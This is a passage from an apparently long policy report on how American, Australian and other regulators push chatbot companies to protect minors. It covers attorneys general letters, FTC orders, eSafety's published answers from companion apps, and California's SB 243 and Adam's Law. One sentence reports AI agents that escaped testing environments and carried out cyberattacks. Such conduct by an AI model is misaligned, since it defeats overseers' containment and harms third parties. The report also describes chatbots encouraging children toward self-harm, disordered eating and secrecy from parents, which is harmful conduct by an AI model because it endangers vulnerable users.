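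Teenagers have their own claims to privacy and information. A gay teenager may ask a chatbot questions that would be dangerous to ask at home, and a girl with an eating disorder may stop asking for help if she expects her mother to see every message. General Comment 25 says that parents' monitoring should be proportionate to the child's capacities, and that children should not need a parent's consent to use counselling services. The best argument for still alerting parents is that privacy can't justify silence when a child's life is in danger. Limiting alerts to signs of serious and immediate danger balances privacy and safety better than sending full transcripts or no alerts, although a mistaken alert could still expose a secret. Teenagers' right to information is also a reason to object to crude filters, because a chatbot that rightly refuses to give the girl a starvation diet should still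 tell her frankly what starvation does to her body.

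## How do regulators make companies explain and commit themselves?

A company knows things about its chatbot that outside testers cannot find out, such as which models it runs, how often its filters fail and how many people work on safety. Since August 2025, regulators have tried to get this information, and promises of better safeguards, without first going to court. American attorneys general have sent joint letters, and the FTC and Australia's eSafety have sent formal demands. Companies must answer only the formal demands, and neither the letters nor the demands can force them to change their products.

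| Instrument | Must the company answer? | What the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Attorneys general's joint letters, August and December 2025 | No | The letters and a few comments to the press |
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Yes | The questions, but no findings |
| eSafety information notices, October 2025 | Yes, or face civil penalties | A summary of the answers, published in March 2026 |

### A warning without demands

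On 25 August 2025, the attorneys general of 42 states and two US territories wrote to the heads of the main American chatbot companies (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They addressed the letter to Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies (the owner of Character.AI), Google, Luka, Meta, Microsoft, Nomi AI, OpenAI, Perplexity AI, Replika and xAI. These 13 names cover 12 businesses, because Luka makes Replika.

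The attorneys general were reacting mainly to Meta's internal rules, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Jonathan Skrmetti, one of the four who led the effort, argued that approving such guidelines is different from having a faulty algorithm, which a company can fix. The group also cited lawsuits alleging that one chatbot steered a teenager towards suicide and that another hinted to a teenager that he should kill his parents. It did not mention eating disorders or drugs.

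The letter ends with a threat: "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." But the attorneys general set no deadline, asked no questions and listed no safeguards. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that they had proposed no specific enforcement action.

Companies therefore had little to respond to. Replika called the behaviour described in the letter indefensible and said it had designed its app only for adults, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. It listed existing safeguards, including age limits at sign-up and content filters, and promised nothing new. Meta did not immediately respond to 404 Media.

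A letter is harder for a company to ignore when the sender has power over something the company wants. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware told OpenAI that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reports that the two officials have unusual powers over OpenAI because it is a nonprofit. They were also reviewing its plans to restructure.

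### Sixteen demands and a deadline

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories wrote to the same 13 addressees. California had signed in August but not in December, although 11 of the 13 addresses on the letter are in that state.

The second letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2025), covers a wider range of harm. Its examples include chatbots playing adult characters that drew children into sexual role-play and told them to hide it from their parents. Other chatbots encouraged eating disorders, experimenting with drugs and alcohol, or violence such as a shooting at a factory.

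The attorneys general presented their ten examples as conversations that parents had publicly reported, but eight cite ParentsTogether Action's persona test of Character.AI, and a ninth cites a news story about chatbots grooming children that appeared to cover the same test. The examples are good evidence about Character.AI in 2025 but weak evidence about the other companies. The attorneys general also said that many of their offices had received similar complaints, but gave no number.

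They warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking state laws on defective products, warnings, unfair practices and children's privacy. They also noted that encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states. Because such offences usually require intent, the civil claims are the more serious threat.

The letter asks for 16 changes. Before releasing a model, companies should test it for harmful replies and publish the results. They should recall a product if they can't stop its dangerous output. Independent auditors should examine the models, and outside researchers should be free to publish their findings without the company's approval. Companies should also keep a public log of incidents, set response times (the letter suggests 24 hours for high-risk replies) and notify users who may have seen harmful output. Named executives should be responsible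 for safety, and safety decisions should be separate from revenue decisions.

Only three of the 16 demands directly address the content at issue here. Companies should prevent chatbots from sending child accounts replies that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents. They should publish a protocol for when they will alert parents, police or mental health professionals. They should also adapt conversations to the user's age. Eating disorders appear among the examples but not in any of the demands.

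Most of the other demands concern "sycophantic and delusional" output. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include every factual mistake a chatbot makes. A company could fairly object that it can't promptly notify every user who has received a potentially harmful error. Demands such as putting a permanent warning on the screen or publishing a log of incidents are much easier to meet, and anyone can check whether a company has done so.

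The companies had until 16 January 2026, just over five weeks, to confirm that they would make the changes. The attorneys general also asked them to arrange meetings with officials in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*. *Tech Companies Should Curb 'Sycophantic and Delusional' AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that OpenAI told the press it was reviewing the letter and Microsoft declined to comment. Google and Character.AI did not respond to reporters.

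No company appears to have published a formal answer, before the deadline or since. Some may have replied privately, because the attorneys general asked for responses by email. But parents can't rely on a private promise, and researchers can't check whether the company kept it.

### What a letter without legal force can do

Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force. But they can make it harder for a company to claim in a later case that it did not know of a danger. Florida's attorney general, for example, signed both letters before suing OpenAI in June 2026.

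States have since moved from requesting promises to gathering evidence. In June 2026, a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). By October, eight states had sued the company (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). The letters may have contributed to these steps, but news reports and lawsuits by families were also pushing the states to act.

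A company's voluntary changes may not last. When Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the court that the company's limits on minors were incomplete and not compulsory. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports their warning that a buyer could reverse those limits. Several states, including Illinois, had been investigating the company since the 2024 lawsuit over a boy's death and had identified possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Almost two years after that lawsuit, the company's ban on open-ended chat was still voluntary.

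### The FTC's questions

In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Each was an "Order to File a Special Report" (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026), so each company had to give the agency a written account of its practices.

In its orders, the FTC asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. It also asked what they tell parents about the risks, how they enforce their own age limits, and what they do with personal information from conversations. All three commissioners voted for the orders.

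These questions could uncover causes that persona tests miss. A tester can record a flirtatious reply, but only the company can explain whether the chatbot broke its rules or followed them. A journalist made Meta's rules on romantic chats public, but an order requiring companies to explain how they approve a chatbot's behaviour might have revealed them earlier. Answers about revenue could also help settle whether companies reward staff for keeping teenagers talking.

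OpenAI promised to engage constructively and answer the FTC directly, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). But the public has so far learned almost nothing from the answers. The FTC's report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to Miller and Swift's *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (2026). By early December, nearly 15 months after the orders, the agency appeared to have published no findings and brought no case based on them.

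The FTC's chatbot study is not slow by the agency's standards. Its study of social media companies took from December 2020 to September 2024. But chatbots change faster than the FTC completes its studies. When the agency issued its orders, Character.AI still let minors chat freely with its characters and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT for Teens. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he did not want to describe an industry that had since changed. He said the agency had chosen the companies "very selectively" so that the study would not last forever.

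The selection makes sense if the aim is to cover the chatbots that most children use. But Chai, Nomi and Replika received no orders, although smaller companion services may have the weakest safeguards.

Ferguson also expects the study to inform the FTC's enforcement strategy. The agency's more recent action against AI companies appears to be separate. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency issued subpoenas, which are also binding, the following month. CBS News connects the investigation with AI agents that escaped testing environments and carried out cyberattacks, not with conversations between chatbots and minors.

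### Australia publishes the answers

Australia's notices have revealed far more about how companies protect children. On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent them to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI. The law required the companies to explain how, between July and September 2025, they had met the Basic Online Safety Expectations, the government's list of steps that online services should take. The expectations themselves are not directly enforceable.

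eSafety chose services that were popular with Australian children and stressed that its choice did not mean they were worse than others. It sent all four the same kinds of questions about the same three months, which makes their answers easier to compare than most company statements.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age assurance | No | No | No | No |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No | No | No |
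| Checked users' messages for self-harm | All models | Some models | Half of models | No models |
| Checked replies for self-harm | All relevant models | Most relevant models | Unclear | No models |
| Red-teaming | All models | All models | Some models | Some models |
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed reports: pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 | No rule against it |
| Confirmed reports: child sexual exploitation | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
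| Confirmed reports: self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | No rule against it |

All four services relied on self-reported ages, app store ratings, or both. App store ratings offered little protection because Apple's age limits applied only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Character.AI, Nomi and Chub AI said they permanently banned or suspended users they found to be under the minimum age, while Chai took no action against them.

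The failure to direct users to help is one of the most serious findings, because a helpline message is among the cheapest safeguards a company can add. Chub AI did not look for signs of self-harm in users' messages. eSafety lists Chai among the three services that did not direct users to help, but elsewhere in the same report Chai states that a substitute model provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". eSafety does not explain the discrepancy. Character.AI checked users' messages against a list of terms, and for minors it also ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies.

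eSafety had also asked whether the services used sentiment analysis to notice when a conversation took a turn for the worse. None did, although Character.AI said it was developing such a tool. Nomi replied that a well-trained model learns to recognise distress and respond with empathy by itself. That may sometimes be true, but it gave the regulator no separate safeguard to examine.

### Filters with unknown error rates

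Companion services often run several models, such as one for text and another for images, and a filter on one does not protect users of the rest. Chub AI checked none of its models' replies and said it had instead chosen models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Nomi checked users' messages for self-harm and pornography on half the models it used, but not on its own model.

The published report gives conflicting figures for how thoroughly Nomi checked replies. The share of Nomi's models with no self-harm check is 17% in the text but 83% in the description of the accompanying chart. If Nomi ran six models, as its percentages suggest, either one or five had no check.

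Red-teaming also varied between companies. Chub AI tested some of its models and made no changes as a result. Nomi said it held back models that failed its self-harm tests, and Character.AI said it retrained classifiers and updated its policies. These responses matter more than whether a company tests at all, because testing protects users only if the company acts on the results.

eSafety asked for the error rate of every filtering tool, which would have been the most useful number in the report. Chub AI had none. Nomi had once recorded rates for some tools but no longer did, and Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said its methods did not produce an error rate, but that it measured precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags.

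Recall and precision both matter. The classifier in the earlier example caught 950 dangerous messages, a recall of 95%, but it also wrongly flagged 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision was only about 9%. Its operator could truthfully report that it filters every message, even though its reviewers spent most of their time on false alarms. eSafety's report does not include Character.AI's figures or an assessment of how well any of the tools worked.

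### Staff numbers and user reports

Character.AI had 37 safety staff, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors, for a service with millions of characters. Chai had 6.5, including engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety. The two companies may have counted part-time work differently, so their totals are only roughly comparable. Nomi had seven employees in total and said they shared the safety work. It is understandable that such a small company has no dedicated safety team, but this also raises the question of whether it can safely run an intimate chatbot that children may reach.

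The numbers of confirmed reports need more care, partly because the services differ in size. They also cover users of all ages worldwide and include only reports that the company confirmed as breaches of its own terms of service. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit the promotion of self-harm, so it could not record a breach on either subject. A company that has no rule against a type of content can therefore appear to have no problem with it. Chub AI's 47 reports of child sexual exploitation all concerned drawings and came from trusted flaggers, who are people or organisations with recognised expertise in spotting such material.

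The answers also revealed weak responses to users who sought abuse material. Neither Chai nor Nomi said it reported such material to the authorities or to the American clearing house for these reports, although companies based in the United States have a legal duty to do so. Nomi suspended users for only seven days when they repeatedly tried to generate it, which eSafety considered inadequate.

### What changed after the notices

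All three services that stayed in Australia reported changes before eSafety published its findings. In early 2026, Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed the chat function for those under 18. Nomi improved its detection of self-harm and abuse material and promised further age assurance. Chai upgraded its system for user reports, began redirecting some harmful messages and stopped offering free chat in Australia from 8 March 2026.

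eSafety called the companies' moves positive developments, but other pressures may explain several of them. Character.AI was facing lawsuits and had announced its worldwide ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025. Chai ended free access the day before the last of Australia's binding codes on age-restricted material took effect. Chai's change is also the least convincing as a protection for children. A subscription may discourage casual users, but it doesn't establish anyone's age, and the teenagers most attached to a companion may be the most willing to pay.

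Chub AI left Australia. In its announcement, eSafety presented this as following the notice process, but the company blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, 15 days before the formal notice. Earlier contact with eSafety may have contributed, since eSafety's report says the company decided to leave while the regulator was in contact with services about the expectations. Before the full block, Australians who searched for some restricted characters received a message suggesting a way round the restriction.

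Australian children probably lost little when Chub AI, which had no checks on its replies and no safety staff, withdrew. About 0.4% of children aged 10 to 17 in eSafety's survey had used it, which suggests roughly 10,000 nationwide, though that estimate rests on about eight children. The withdrawal did not help children in other countries. It also shows a limit of compulsory questions, because a small company with few Australian customers can leave for less than it would cost to hire moderators, while OpenAI or Meta would give up far more.

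### How far can the answers be trusted?

eSafety did not test the services or otherwise verify what the companies told it. Some answers are nevertheless more credible than others. Chub AI had no obvious reason to invent its lack of filters, and Nomi gained nothing by reporting that it had no dedicated safety staff. Favourable claims need more checking. Character.AI reported classifiers on all its relevant models and stricter ones for minors, yet ParentsTogether Action's testers recorded frequent harmful replies to child personas the same year. Both accounts can be true, because a filter may examine every reply and still miss many harmful ones.

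The notices are most useful for explaining such failures. If a tester gets a dangerous reply from Nomi, the company's answers can show whether a filter missed it or no filter was running on that model, which the transcript can't show. The answers also suggest what to fix. eSafety says it will use the findings when it enforces the binding codes, which allow it to demand changes that it can't demand through a notice.

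Some of the report's information was out of date when it was published in March 2026. It mostly described the previous July to September, when Character.AI still allowed minors to chat. eSafety reduced the problem by asking the companies about later changes before publication. It could do more with periodic notices, which, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*, require reports at regular intervals. The notices to the four companion services required only a single report. Asking the same questions every six months would show whether Nomi had kept its promise on age assurance and whether Chai's filters had improved.

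eSafety withheld some details to protect public safety, and it published percentages instead of the number of models each company used. Publishing a full list of blocked words or of the weakest filters would help people evade them. Parents and researchers can judge a service without those details, but they need to know roughly how often its safeguards miss a message about self-harm. A regulator could publish that rate without revealing which messages get through.

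To get that number, eSafety would have to specify how companies measure it, because the four services either had no error rates or described them in different ways. It could give each company the same set of test conversations and require results for accounts registered to minors. Its own staff could then repeat a sample of those conversations in the live app. This would cost more than a questionnaire. Companies might also tune their filters to the test, so eSafety would need to keep some conversations secret and replace them regularly.

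## What do United States laws require of chatbot companies?

Congress has not passed a law on what chatbots may say to minors, so the rules come from the states, and California's are the most detailed. Its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter one, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law"), on 10 September 2026, but most of its requirements don't start until July 2027.

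### What SB 243 requires

Two of SB 243's main duties protect users of every age. An operator must make clear that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It must also have a crisis protocol, published on its website, to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that operators must warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, and must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports are due from July 2027.

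Other duties in SB 243 apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never learns its users' ages has no extra duties to minors. An operator that does know must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims describes the last duty as covering sexually explicit images and replies that directly instruct a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Much of the written role-play that testers recorded on Character.AI might fall outside it. SB 243 has no rule on eating disorders, drugs or violence.

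Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, the same month he signed SB 243. According to a California Legislature analysis, he objected that AB 1064 would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for young people and promised to develop another bill the following year. The result is Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI after his death.

### Why Adam's Law may cover ChatGPT

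Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot: an AI system that gives humanlike replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. An assistant probably meets the definition if it remembers earlier chats and comforts a lonely teenager who asks it to.

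This broad scope covers the assistants that many children confide in, and companies have more reason to fight it than any other part of the laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for the American broadcaster NPR that technology companies have tried to word state rules to exempt some key products. California exempts customer service bots, certain video game bots, stand-alone voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers provide only for education or work. None of these exemptions clearly fits ChatGPT or Gemini.

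### Check ages or treat everyone as a child

From 1 January 2027, every operator of a companion chatbot in California must either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for minors. An operator therefore cannot avoid providing those protections by not learning users' ages. Many other states' chatbot laws impose duties only once a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor.

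For apps, the operator relies mainly on an age signal from the phone's operating system or app store. Where there is no signal, as on a website, the operator must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor. The standard for that determination will come from the California Attorney General's proposed rules for social media. A user's own declaration of age does not count as proof under the proposed rules.

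A company can avoid the age check by treating every user as a minor, but this would drive away many adults because the law limits minors to two hours a day and forbids romantic role-play with them. Those limits would be workable for a homework helper but not for a company that sells virtual partners.

Operators can also exclude minors altogether. They must then check ages and publish a description of how they do it, but they are exempt from nearly all the other new duties. For a small company, this will often be the cheapest option. Adam's Law may therefore lead many companies to ban minors, even though Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it amounted to a ban.

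### One company's path to compliance

Pipit is an invented company with 30 employees and $20 million in yearly revenue. Its app lets users chat with fictional characters, and Pipit decides to keep admitting users aged 13 and over. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which sets out what Pipit must do from 1 July 2027.

Before Pipit releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, it must assess the risks to minors. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. Pipit has to summarise its test results, describe its methods and name the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it found. Pipit does not have to assess a chatbot that it released before July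 and has not substantially changed, but the other duties still apply.

The law sets no pass mark for these tests, and Pipit doesn't have to publish the results. It publishes only a child safety policy that describes its precautions in general terms. Parents will therefore learn that Pipit has a self-harm filter but not how often the filter fails. eSafety could not get that information from companion services in Australia either.

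If a 15-year-old girl opens an account, Pipit must switch off push notifications and the memory that carries details from one conversation into the next. It must end a continuous session after one hour and limit her to two hours a day across all its chatbots. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, Pipit can turn memory on by default if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safeguards, for example by bringing up risky subjects again.

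These defaults are stronger than ordinary parental controls because they stay in place even if no parent links an account. That helps children whose parents don't know they use a companion chatbot. The daily limit is easier to get around, since the girl can open another company's app after two hours with Pipit. Parents can also block access entirely for a child under 16, and Pipit must promote its parental controls to parents.

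The law also requires Pipit to take reasonable measures to prevent certain conduct by its characters. They must not encourage a minor to self-harm, use narcotics or alcohol, engage in disordered eating or hurt other people, or discourage her from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern. They also must not express romantic interest, claim to be human or to have emotions, flatter her excessively, or encourage her to rely on them for emotional support. These rules address emotional manipulation, which ParentsTogether Action's testers encountered on Character.AI and SB 243 barely covers.

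On sexual content, Adam's Law uses California's general definition of obscene matter, and obscenity is hard to prove in court. The ban on romantic interest may do more to prevent sexual role-play, because a prosecutor could cite a character's flirting without arguing about how explicit it was.

As with a deception claim, one bad reply would not be enough to prove a violation. If a character praised the girl for skipping meals, a prosecutor would still have to show that Pipit had failed to take reasonable measures. Some items are also vague. For example, there is no agreed way to measure whether flattery is "disproportionate to the context". A court could also find that such rules restrict lawful speech.

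### Must the company tell parents about a threat of self-harm?

Under Adam's Law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm by a child must take at least one of two actions. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child it is doing so, unless notifying the parent could seriously endanger the child. Or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly to the 988 national crisis line or an equivalent service. Eichen and Leong describe this requirement correctly, but press reports have overstated it by saying that companies must alert parents when a child threatens self-harm.

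Pipit could therefore choose the crisis line every time and never alert a parent to a threat. If the girl has no linked parent, the crisis line is the only one of the two actions it can take. The duty to tell a parent is firmer if Pipit knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. It must then notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, which would help a family that wants to sue.

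The choice protects a teenager whose parents are part of the danger. But it lets a company comply by only showing a button, which the teenager may ignore, as the earlier study of adults in crisis suggests. A stronger rule would require companies to do both whenever they can safely tell a linked parent.

### Audits and penalties

Independent auditors must check operators' compliance every two years. For chatbots already available, the first audits are due by 1 January 2029. The auditor signs the report under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the state's Attorney General and publishes a shorter one. The Attorney General can see the full report only by requesting it with good cause, and must keep it confidential.

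Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The exemption spares Pipit a large expense, but it also covers most companies of the kind whose safeguards looked weakest in eSafety's inquiry, almost certainly including Nomi. A company's size is a poor measure of the danger it poses, because even a small service can hold intimate conversations with thousands of children.

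Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Pipit negligently left the time limit off for 2,000 Californian minors, it could owe $10 million, half its yearly revenue. The penalty for a faulty filter would be harder to estimate, because the law doesn't define which children count as affected. It might be all the minors who used the app or only those who received a harmful reply.

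A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can also sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and forbidden conduct, but not over a missing risk assessment. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress. Earlier drafts of the bill, published by CalMatters (2026), included punitive damages, automatic delivery of full audit reports to the Attorney General, and a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed all three before passing the bill.

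The law phases in over five years:

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Operators must determine ages or protect every user as a minor |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, crisis protocols for minors, default limits, parental controls, rules on conduct and advertising |
| 1 January 2028 | Operators must have tested whether children and parents can find the safety settings; the Attorney General must have opened a channel for public complaints |
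| 1 January 2029 | First audits due from large operators |
| 1 January 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors when it takes effect in January 2027, but the replacements don't start until July. For those six months, neither law will require break reminders for minors or specific measures against sexual content. The general crisis protocol will remain in force, and companies can still be liable under older laws. The practical damage may be small, since few operators are likely to remove safeguards that they must soon restore, but a family whose child is harmed during those months will have fewer grounds to sue.

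### How other states differ

New York's law on AI companions has applied since November 2025. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. The same rules apply to adults and minors.

| Law | Chatbots covered | What triggers the duties | Public penalties | Private right to sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
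| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, probably including many assistants | Any user for the crisis protocol; knowledge that a user is a minor for the extra duties | None set in the law itself | Yes: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| California, Adam's Law | The same | Admitting minors, or not determining users' ages | Up to $5,000 per affected child, or $15,000 if intentional | Yes, for actual harm |
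| New York, 2025 law | Companions that simulate a sustained relationship | Any user | Up to $15,000 a day | No |

Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, whether or not it counts as a companion, according to Eichen and Leong. This rule is simpler to apply and harder to evade than California's test of whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs, but it also covers services that few children would confide in.

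### Bills before Congress

The strictest federal proposal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. It would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). It had not become law by early December. Civil liberties groups object that its language is too broad, The Record reports in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

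The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) mainly concerns social media. Its central provision, a duty of care, would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that their design causes to minors. The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved the bill in August 2026 as part of a wider package. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that the package would also require AI companies to offer "family accounts" through which parents could manage a child's use of chatbots.

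The House of Representatives had passed its own version, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June, according to EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026). It has no duty of care, and Senate sponsors said it would not pass the Senate. The House thus rejected much the same general duty that California's legislators removed from Adam's Law. A general duty covers dangers that nobody thought to list, which is valuable when products change every few months, but a list gives companies clearer instructions and is easier to defend in court against a charge of vagueness.

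In November, senators still hoped to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes one that would let more victims of sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Two senators also proposed to stop companies from forcing cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. Neither measure would set rules for a chatbot's replies, although the arbitration bill could help families who sue over them. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse.

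### Could a federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state laws by replacing them or preventing states from enforcing them. President Trump has pressed for this since December 2025, when he issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order asked his advisers to draft a federal override that would leave state child safety laws in place. That exception applies only to the draft, not to the lawsuits against state AI laws that the order also told the Justice Department to prepare. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that six months after the order, states were increasingly passing the kind of laws he had warned against.

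Proposals in Congress vary widely in how much state law they would displace. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Adam's Law would probably survive, because it regulates companies that make chatbots available to users rather than the development of models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a federal duty of care.

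*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also offered to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws. The office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of KOSA, preferred what it called "subject-matter" pre-emption. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed the deal, this approach would bar states only from regulating the topics in the federal package.

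This option would be milder for most AI laws, but it could be harsher for laws about children. If the package included rules on chatbots and minors, it would override state laws on that subject, including Adam's Law. A promise to exempt child-safety laws from a general override would do little to protect them if a child-safety bill then overrode them.

This helps explain why groups that want a federal law have been wary of the deal. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that children's advocates were uncomfortable with pre-emption and that the White House was divided over how far pre-emption should go. Senator Richard Blumenthal, another sponsor of KOSA, said pre-emption "should not be a part of it, period", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

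Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. They also gained full control of six more state governments. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) predicts that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard closer.

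### Are California's rules too strict or too weak?

OpenAI supported SB 1119, but much of the industry did not. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would burden start-ups disproportionately. Both positions make commercial sense. OpenAI had already built parental controls and a teen version that avoids romantic role-play, so it has less left to build than Pipit. The exemption from audits addresses only part of the start-ups' complaint, because a small company must still check ages, link parents' accounts and assess each major update.

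OpenAI's support also doesn't prove that the law is strict enough. ChatGPT already had many of the features that Adam's Law requires when it did badly in CCDH's October 2026 test. The law will lead to better results only if prosecutors treat such failures as evidence that a company didn't take reasonable measures, instead of checking that the features exist.

Some child advocates were unhappy with the bill for similar reasons. Groups asked the Assembly for stronger amendments, and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an earlier version that the campaign group Encode AI supported. The dropped duty to avoid unreasonable risk would have helped most, because courts would have had to consider whether the chatbot was actually safe. Punitive damages matter less when penalties can already reach half of a small company's revenue, though they might have been the more effective threat against OpenAI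 or Google.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) objects to the overall direction of state policy. In its report, Ambrose counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of rules would complicate compliance without protecting children well. She also argues that states are copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media policy, where she says they failed.

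Her case against bans is the strongest of these. The evidence that companions harm the average teenager is too weak to justify the GUARD Act's complete ban, which would also stop companies from offering carefully designed companions. Her objection to age verification applies less to California. For apps, Adam's Law relies first on a signal from the device, which is similar to the child setting she recommends. The intrusive checks she fears are more likely on websites, where adults may have to scan their faces or show identification.

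Differing state laws burden companies, but counting bills exaggerates the burden, because most bills never become law and the requirements of those that do can overlap. Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same methods of age estimation will satisfy both California and Colorado. Differences in scope cause more trouble, because a company may have to treat the same chatbot as a companion in one state, as an ordinary assistant in another, and in a third as a service the law covers whether or not it is a companion. The company could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then a Californian limit on how long teenagers may chat would also apply to teenagers in Ohio.

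A single federal standard would solve that problem, but Miller (2026) argues in *Understanding the Debate Over Online Child Safety* that Congress should impose one only if it includes strong protections for children. Without a duty of care, the KIDS Act would be a poor replacement for Adam's Law. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states add to it. Companies would still face some differences between states, but the minimum would protect children in states without a chatbot law and leave California's protections in place.

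## What do other countries require?

Australia, Britain and the European Union regulate chatbots mainly through laws written for websites, social media or personal data. Australia has extended its online safety rules to all chatbots, while Britain and the EU cover some but not others that are about as dangerous. The earlier example of an AI assistant writing a starvation diet for a 15-year-old girl is a useful test of these laws because an adult could lawfully receive the same diet.

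### Australia's codes

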